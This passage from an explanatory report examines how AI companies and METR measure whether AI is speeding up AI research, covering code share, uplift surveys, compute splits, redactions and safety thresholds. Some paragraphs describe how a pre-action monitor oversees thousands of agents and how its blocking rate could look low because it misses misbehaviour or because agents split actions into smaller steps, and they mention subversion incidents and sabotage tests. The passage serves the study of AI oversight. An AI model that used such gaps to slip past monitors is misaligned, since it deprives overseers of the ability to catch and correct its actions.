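The 26% figure depends on judgement. At least 64% of the work was at level 3, just below the line, and moving a tenth of that work up one level would have raised the share led by AI to about 32%. Anthropic concedes that the boundary between the two levels is subjective. The share also depends on how much each task counts. A company could count ten small repairs and one new training method as eleven equal tasks, or weight them by the hours or compute they took.

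The oversight figures come from a system in which about 30,000 agents work at any one time. A monitor checks each action before an agent takes it. In August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 20,000. Other software reviews transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, of which some 50 go to people for closer review. A low blocking rate could mean that agents rarely misbehave, or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. Sabotage tests would help to distinguish between these explanations, because the testers know how many attempts took place.

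Anthropic reported that safety work took about 6% of its R&D compute in a sample week in July. The share was about 12% when counting only AI-driven research. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

Chan and colleagues suggest comparing compute for internal AI agents with compute for customers. This is more useful than the split between safety and other research, which reveals little about acceleration. If internal use grows much faster than customer use, AI is probably taking over more of the research, whereas equal growth may only mean that the company is getting bigger. The 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute that went to AI coding, mentioned earlier, is evidence of this kind.

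According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared eleven days before Anthropic's three measurements. It announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

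By mid-August, the median member of the research organisation was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at customer prices, and the top tenth by usage were each using more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, roughly equivalent to one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people.

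None of these figures measures progress. An agent that spends ten hours on a task adds more to the total than one that finishes in an hour. The number of experiments per researcher comes closer to measuring progress, and in August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But the company's computing capacity also grew substantially over that period, so part of the increase may not be due to AI agents.

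The same publication reports that agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what agents produced. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to grow more slowly than these metrics.

### Why AI can do more of the work without speeding it up as much

AI changes which tasks people choose to do. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic presents this as work that would not have happened otherwise, so counting it as four years of saved time would greatly exaggerate the gain.

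The tasks still done by people can also limit how fast a project goes, an effect engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose AI takes over 26% of the hours in a research project and needs no supervision. The remaining 74% still takes as long as before, so the project finishes 1.35 times as fast. If AI took over 90% of the hours, the project could go 10 times as fast, and at 95% it could go 20 times as fast. A late rise of five percentage points can therefore matter far more than an early rise of 25. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last bottleneck could accelerate progress dramatically while barely changing their metrics.

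Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck in development if people cannot read code as quickly as Claude writes it. The company now has Claude check every proposed code change, and found in a retrospective test that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

Research judgement may be harder to automate. Anthropic tested Claude models on 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive turn. It showed each model the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, won 64%. Because Anthropic chose only moments when its researchers had gone wrong, the test can't show that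 Claude has better judgement than they do. The improvement between models is more informative, though it depends on Claude judging other Claude models' ideas fairly.

Anthropic argues that steady progress does not need much of this judgement, since most advances come from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If so, the need for human judgement limits research less than sceptics assume. In the company's most striking example of autonomous research, Claude agents recovered 97% of a performance gap in a safety problem, compared with 23% for two human researchers. But people had still chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

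### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa tried to estimate the true gain in an analysis that other METR staff dispute.

The simplest version treats research output as a product of two inputs, code and everything else:

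output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

This formula assumes a particular answer to how well code can substitute for other research work. Other answers turn out to make little difference.

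| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code is a poor substitute) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (code is a good substitute) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers have little use for more of it and move their time there. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which frees many hours. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up explains the same output. The effects of substitutability and the size of the speed-up nearly cancel.

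The estimate is much more sensitive to β. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if coding took up 30% of researchers' time before AI, and 4.3 if it took up 70%. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about this number.

The lines of code may not be equivalent either. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a given piece of work when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4. Kwa also considers that AI may help less with high-stakes code than with routine code. Together, these adjustments bring the uplift down to about 2. Researchers may also write barely useful code because coding has become so easy, such as an elaborate viewer for data they will look at once.

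Kwa's final estimate is an uplift of around 2.5 from coding agents alone. Help with other tasks would increase it. For example, if AI made non-coding work 1.3 times as productive, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Proportional growth slowed from 2.3-fold in one quarter to 1.4-fold in the next, but two quarters are too few to establish a trend.

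### Trials and surveys

A more direct way to measure uplift is to have people do some tasks with AI and others without it. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson recommended that AI companies use randomised trials and staff surveys to get early warning that AI is accelerating AI progress.

The best-known productivity trial is the one METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. METR randomly decided whether the developers could use AI on each task, and compared how long the two groups of tasks took. Random assignment matters because developers would otherwise use AI where they expected it to help, and the comparison would mix up the effect of AI with differences between tasks.

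The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they were about 20% slower with it. The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the AI systems of early 2025 were far weaker than those of late 2026. The 40-point gap between belief and measurement is still relevant because surveys rely on the same kind of belief. METR knows of no other study that compared a survey with a field experiment for the same people and the same measure.

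METR ran another trial in late 2025 and announced in February 2026 that it was changing the design. Kwa explains that by then AI helped so much that developers were reluctant to work without it, which made a randomised trial impractical.

This reluctance can hide the effect a trial is meant to measure. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take a day without AI, and AI makes four of them four times as fast but doesn't help with the rest. The full set then takes five days with AI instead of eight. If the developer leaves those four tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI, the trial will show no benefit. Trials also become more expensive as AI improves, because the extra hours of unaided work have to be paid for.

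Surveys are cheaper and can cover models that nobody outside a company can use. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The survey distinguished the speed of work from its value. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour may have saved two days of work, but the dashboard might add almost nothing to the project.

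| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Gain in speed, March 2026 | 3 times |
| Gain in value, March 2026 (three wordings) | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Gain in value, March 2025 (from memory) | 1.3 times |
| Gain in value, March 2027 (forecast) | 2.5 times |

The sample was not representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and many other respondents came from its staff's networks. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

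Anthropic's internal poll in March 2026 produced a higher figure. The median estimate among 130 research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording was meant to exclude extra low-value tasks, but respondents still had to imagine working without tools they use every day. Anthropic thought the true uplift was somewhat lower.

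METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work. It also suggests asking the same people repeatedly, so that analysts can compare each forecast with the later answer.

### From uplift to overall progress

Even a reliable figure for uplift would not directly give the speed of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes four meanings of uplift, including serial and parallel speed-up. A fourfold serial speed-up is equivalent to making every employee four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. A fourfold parallel speed-up is equivalent to having four times as many similar employees, which accelerates research much less. In the growth equation discussed earlier, if λ is 0.5 because researchers duplicate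 each other's work, four times the staff only doubles the pace of research.

Redwood Research objects to a claim that Anthropic made when it introduced Mythos Preview. The company said that doubling overall progress would require an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". If the observed uplift was the 4 in the staff poll, the requirement would be about 40. Redwood Research finds that far too high and offers a rough formula:

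research speed = (serial speed-up)^0.55 × (growth of experimental compute)^0.45

It then assumes that two thirds of AI progress comes from research and the rest from larger training runs. If experimental compute stays fixed, a fourfold serial speed-up makes research about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast.

The exponents are guesses, and Redwood Research also considers a labour weight of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies the formula with all three weights.

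| Weight on labour | Overall progress with a fourfold serial speed-up | Serial speed-up needed to double overall progress | Overall progress with a 40-fold serial speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 | 2.3 times |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 5.3 | 5.4 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 | 9.2 times |

Redwood Research trusts the formula only for increases of up to about 30-fold, so the figures in the last column are rough. Still, a 40-fold speed-up more than doubles progress even with the lowest weight on labour. Anthropic's statement is easier to defend if the real uplift was well below 4. Redwood Research guessed that the serial speed-up was about 1.55, and ten times that is within the range of the table's third column.

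The choice of estimate strongly affects how close Anthropic seemed to its own danger threshold, which its safety policy sets at compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. With the central weights, an uplift of 1.55 speeds up overall progress by about 20%, Kwa's 2.5 by about 45%, and the poll's 4 by about 75%. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

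A constant uplift, however large, raises the pace of research only once. A crude survey that a company repeats every quarter with the same questions is therefore more useful for detecting an intelligence explosion than a single careful one.

### Who can check the figures

Outsiders can estimate a few of these numbers. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent researchers start with headcount, which they can partly gather from professional networking sites, and compute, which they can estimate from spending. Companies would have to supply most of the rest, and might understate automation if they feared government intervention. For the more sensitive figures, such as capital share, compute by use and subversion incidents, Chan and colleagues propose confidential reports to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals.

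OpenAI supports legally requiring companies to publicly track progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. The public may still not see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

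Outside evaluators can reach a different conclusion from the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The published metrics could not settle such a disagreement because, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed levels at which the metrics would trigger limits.

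If a company did tie limits to these numbers, it would have a reason to choose favourable definitions. For code per engineer, changing who counts as an engineer might be enough. Anthropic counts anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months as an active contributor. Suppose 1,000 engineers each merge eight times as much code as before, and 500 sales staff then start using AI to write small programs, each merging as much as an engineer used to. The average falls from 8 to 5.7 times the old level, although no engineer has slowed down.

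Other figures are just as easy to shift. If agents divided their work into steps half as large, the number of decisions would double and the blocking rate could halve without any change in behaviour. Even the share of code written by Claude depends on what is counted. The Next Web headlined its report on an Anthropic publication *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's headline for the same publication was *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

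It is easier to verify how much compute a company used than what it was used for. A company could label an experiment as safety research even if its main use was to make models more capable. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition meant to withstand such relabelling. The definition errs toward counting some harmless work as capabilities research rather than letting a company exclude work that speeds up AI progress.

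Companies can also move compute between models instead of relabelling it. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and its reinforcement learning compute on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed compute, so total use hardly changed. Anyone tracking only Astra-class models would have seen a sharp slowdown.

Auditors could detect many changes of definition by keeping a random sample of old tasks, code changes and computing jobs, and reclassifying them whenever a company revised its method. If the new rules put 35% of August's work at level 4 instead of 26%, a later figure of 35% would mean no growth since August.

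## METR's 2026 assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

In 2026, outside evaluators from METR checked Anthropic's figures against the company's internal data. They reported on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Both judgments are very uncertain, and the public cannot see most of the evidence behind them.

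### What METR could examine

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR to do the review. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for such work, although companies give it free use of their models.

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The company's published figures on safety's share of compute therefore remain unchecked.

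METR saw scores for Anthropic's unreleased models and learned when most employees had gained access to each one. Using those dates largely removes the distortion that changing release delays cause in public trends. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores.

### A speed-up of 1.9, or somewhere from 1.1 to 2.9

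The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on the two indices are not directly comparable.

METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then. On METR's chart, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

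The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions used to build the index. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This assumption matters because nobody knows how far apart easy and hard tasks should sit on the scale, and stretching the upper end makes recent gains look larger.

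The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, which would make its later speed-up look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the other models' scores a worse guide to their real ability.

Suppose Anthropic now leads the field and improves by 28 points a year. If its own earlier rate was 15 points a year, it has sped up by a factor of 1.9. If the baseline is instead the best models from all companies, and they had been improving by 20 points a year, the factor is only 1.4. The gap between the two figures could therefore come entirely from the different earlier rates used as baselines.

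Data from unreleased models make a lasting change of pace more plausible. The data from public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview in an otherwise unchanged trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the internal models rule out that explanation. Anthropic's estimate rose from about 1.7, published with an earlier model, to 1.9 with the newer internal models.

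The extra models add less independent evidence than their number suggests, because two of them share dates with public models and are probably versions of the same systems, as dprkay points out. The change in slope is also smaller when the fit allows for a jump at Mythos Preview as well as a steeper trend afterwards.

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
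| 95% interval for uncertainty in the scores | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other assumptions about the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay's fit with a jump at Mythos Preview | 1.63 times |
| The same, with the steeper trend starting ten weeks later | 1.69 times |

METR's overall judgment of "about twice" also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most but not all of the team supported this judgment. METR said a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

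Even a speed-up of 1.5 would have been more than some specialists expected. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

All these figures concern well-specified tasks whose answers a computer or an expert can grade. Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the figures apply to more complex work. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming too easy for its best models, which will make the next estimate harder.

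### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, meaning the extra speed rather than all of Anthropic's progress. If the company is moving at twice its old pace, it would still be moving at about 1.2 times that pace without AI's contribution.

METR had no decisive evidence for this figure. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share either. The interviews did suggest a mechanism. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that implementing a single idea had once taken a day or two, so staff left some experiments undone, and that with AI's help they now tested many more. AI systems were not yet independently making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers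 described "signs of life".

METR is much more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute could still explain part of the pattern if Anthropic divided it unevenly among its models. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have used as much compute as the old trend predicted, while some of the Opus models released after it used less. Anthropic's total compute would then show no unusual growth, but Mythos Preview would still stand out.

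Hiring is another possible explanation. Two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned it, and one of them called it probably the biggest factor. But a staff that grows at a constant rate should help sustain the old pace of progress rather than double it. Hiring would explain the acceleration only if Anthropic had recruited faster than before or recruited much better people.

The rival explanation with the most public support is large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic may have adopted later than OpenAI. nostalgebraist adds that if reasoning models and then AI assistance had each doubled the industry's pace, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as they originally did, but each company's rate of improvement has doubled only once.

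METR accepts part of this argument. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. This is possible, since a new training method could have provided a boost that faded while AI assistance became more useful. But the benchmark scores alone can't show that this happened, because METR's main estimate treats the whole period since October 2025 as one faster trend.

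The timing also needs explaining, because a better model cannot immediately speed up the development of its successors. Researchers have to learn to use it, and new training runs take months. If Mythos Preview was the first model to help greatly, its effect should have appeared well after October 2025. dprkay guesses that the speed-up was about 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently.

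### Conclusions without the evidence

Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so and to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, which include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The growth models depend most on data on algorithmic progress and bottlenecks. Without these data, outsiders cannot estimate the returns to research effort at Anthropic or tell whether experiments are becoming scarce relative to ideas. They also cannot properly judge the rival explanations. One Anthropic researcher told METR that they favoured an explanation based on a factor other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that factor.

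Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason has some merit, because if the redacted details explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could cause the acceleration that the assessment was supposed to warn of.

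Full publication might not settle the question of cause. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. But full publication would have let other analysts interpret the evidence themselves. METR says readers must instead rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

That makes METR's independence important. One team member discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. However, it had already criticised Anthropic publicly that year, and it kept control of its methods and conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena the full assessment.

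### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Staff answered with emoji reactions in a chat program, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence. Individual researchers could also become much faster while AI progress speeds up far less.

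In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out the speed-up in labour needed to double progress. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the unredacted version.

The calculation begins with effective compute, which grows through better software and through more computation for training. AI-assisted researchers speed up only the software. If training compute stays on its old trend, software has to supply all of the additional progress:

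software speed-up = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) / software's normal share of progress

If software normally supplies half of all progress, it must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If it supplies two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 times because the overall speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the pace of software research is proportional to the square root of their product. If experimental compute stays on trend, doubling the pace requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much.

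Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up from AI must keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, the labour speed-up at Anthropic needs to be about tenfold. This is a serial speed-up, in which each researcher does everything ten times as fast.

Each of these assumptions affects the answer. If labour's weight in research is 0.7 instead of 0.5, the range of 4 to 9 becomes 2.7 to 4.8. If the weight is 0.3, the range becomes 10 to 39. If experiments are a strict bottleneck, it's possible that no amount of extra labour would be enough.

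The allowance for harder ideas also depends heavily on how long the acceleration has lasted. If software efficiency normally triples each year, then improves 2.5 times as fast, and the returns to research effort are 1.4, the required labour speed-up starts at 6.3 and rises to about 11 after three months and about 20 after six. Cotra's figure of 10 would fit an acceleration that had recently begun or had built up gradually, but it looks low for a full doubling that began in October 2025.

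METR's uncertainty about the overall speed-up makes an even larger difference. The table leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find and assumes that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall speed-up | Software speed-up needed | Labour speed-up needed with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times |
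| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

The top row is close to Kwa's (2026) estimate that coding agents had raised researchers' output about 2.5-fold in the second quarter of 2026. If both that figure and Cotra's are right, the speed-up roughly quadrupled in about half a year. More capable models might have caused that increase, but an overall speed-up nearer 1.3 would fit Kwa's estimate without such a large increase.

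Cotra finds that the staff poll agrees surprisingly well with the calculation. This agreement is weak support, because people have previously overestimated how much AI helps them and the calculation is consistent with almost any answer between 2 and 40.

### Company thresholds

The version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July 2026 contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, the company crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

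Cotra concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic was more cautious, writing in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" it.

The choice of baseline could change the conclusion. METR compared recent progress with the average rate between March 2024 and October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate was 20% above METR's average, a doubling by METR's measure would be a speed-up of only 1.67 times under the policy. METR warns that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow during that baseline period.

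The causal requirement is easier to meet because AI's role need only be plausible. The loose wording makes sense for an early warning, since a company that waited for proof might wait too long.

The August risk report shows how awkward a sharp cut-off can be. The public version put the speed-up at less than twofold, but Brinsa describes a less definite private version. Its central estimate was slightly below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in that version, which is not meaningfully different from 2 given this much uncertainty. It suggested that "roughly 2" would have informed readers better than "less than 2".

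METR's view that the July models posed little catastrophic risk is compatible with the models having crossed the early warning threshold. A model can make research much faster while people still supervise it closely, and the threshold is meant to prompt action before the danger is high.

In May, METR (2026) judged that the evidence in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, although METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. It objected to the small sample and framing of a staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. By November, METR thought such acceleration had probably happened.

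Other companies have set different tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 reserved its highest level for fully automated AI research. One sign of this was a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 referred to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without giving a number. A twofold speed-up would be at Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's, and whether it met Google DeepMind's would depend on what "substantially" means. Because the thresholds differ, a regulator could not compare the companies by asking which of them had crossed its own.

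### Why doubled progress is not yet an explosion

An intelligence explosion would compress years of progress into months, which is far more than a single doubling of the pace, which compresses two years into one. The pace could also double once and then stay constant. If Anthropic's scores climb by 29 points every year from now on, the company will be on a steeper trend than before, but still a steady one.

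A rising labour speed-up would not prove that AI progress is accelerating either. In Cotra's calculation, the speed-up must keep rising just to maintain the doubled pace of progress as ideas become harder to find. Staff could report a 12-fold speed-up one year and a 24-fold one the next while their models improved no faster in the second year than in the first.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) therefore considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating once that happens, because the whole feedback loop would have to be strong enough to sustain acceleration without additional compute.

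Davidson divides the loop into three links. The first is that more capable AI supplies more research labour, and this now looks much stronger than Davidson had thought. The second is that more labour raises total research effort. If progress doubled without faster growth in compute, the strictest theories of a compute bottleneck must be wrong, but a bottleneck could still appear later. Some improvements may also be discoverable only in larger training runs, in which case research would slow once hardware stopped growing.

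The remaining link, from research effort back to capability, also looks slightly stronger, because some of the recent progress seems to have come from a period when improvements were easier to find, for instance through reinforcement learning. Davidson points out that sceptics cannot dismiss all three links at once. Anyone who doubts that AI supplied much additional labour has to explain the faster progress by larger gains from the same research effort.

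METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The calculation shows how much depends on whether the acceleration compounds, but it isn't evidence that compounding has begun.

The clearest evidence would be another increase in pace, measured with the same index and against the same baseline. dprkay guesses that Anthropic went from 1.5 to 2 times the old pace within 2026, which would be an early example, but the errors in the scores are too large to confirm it. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, and doubts that society could cope with that pace.
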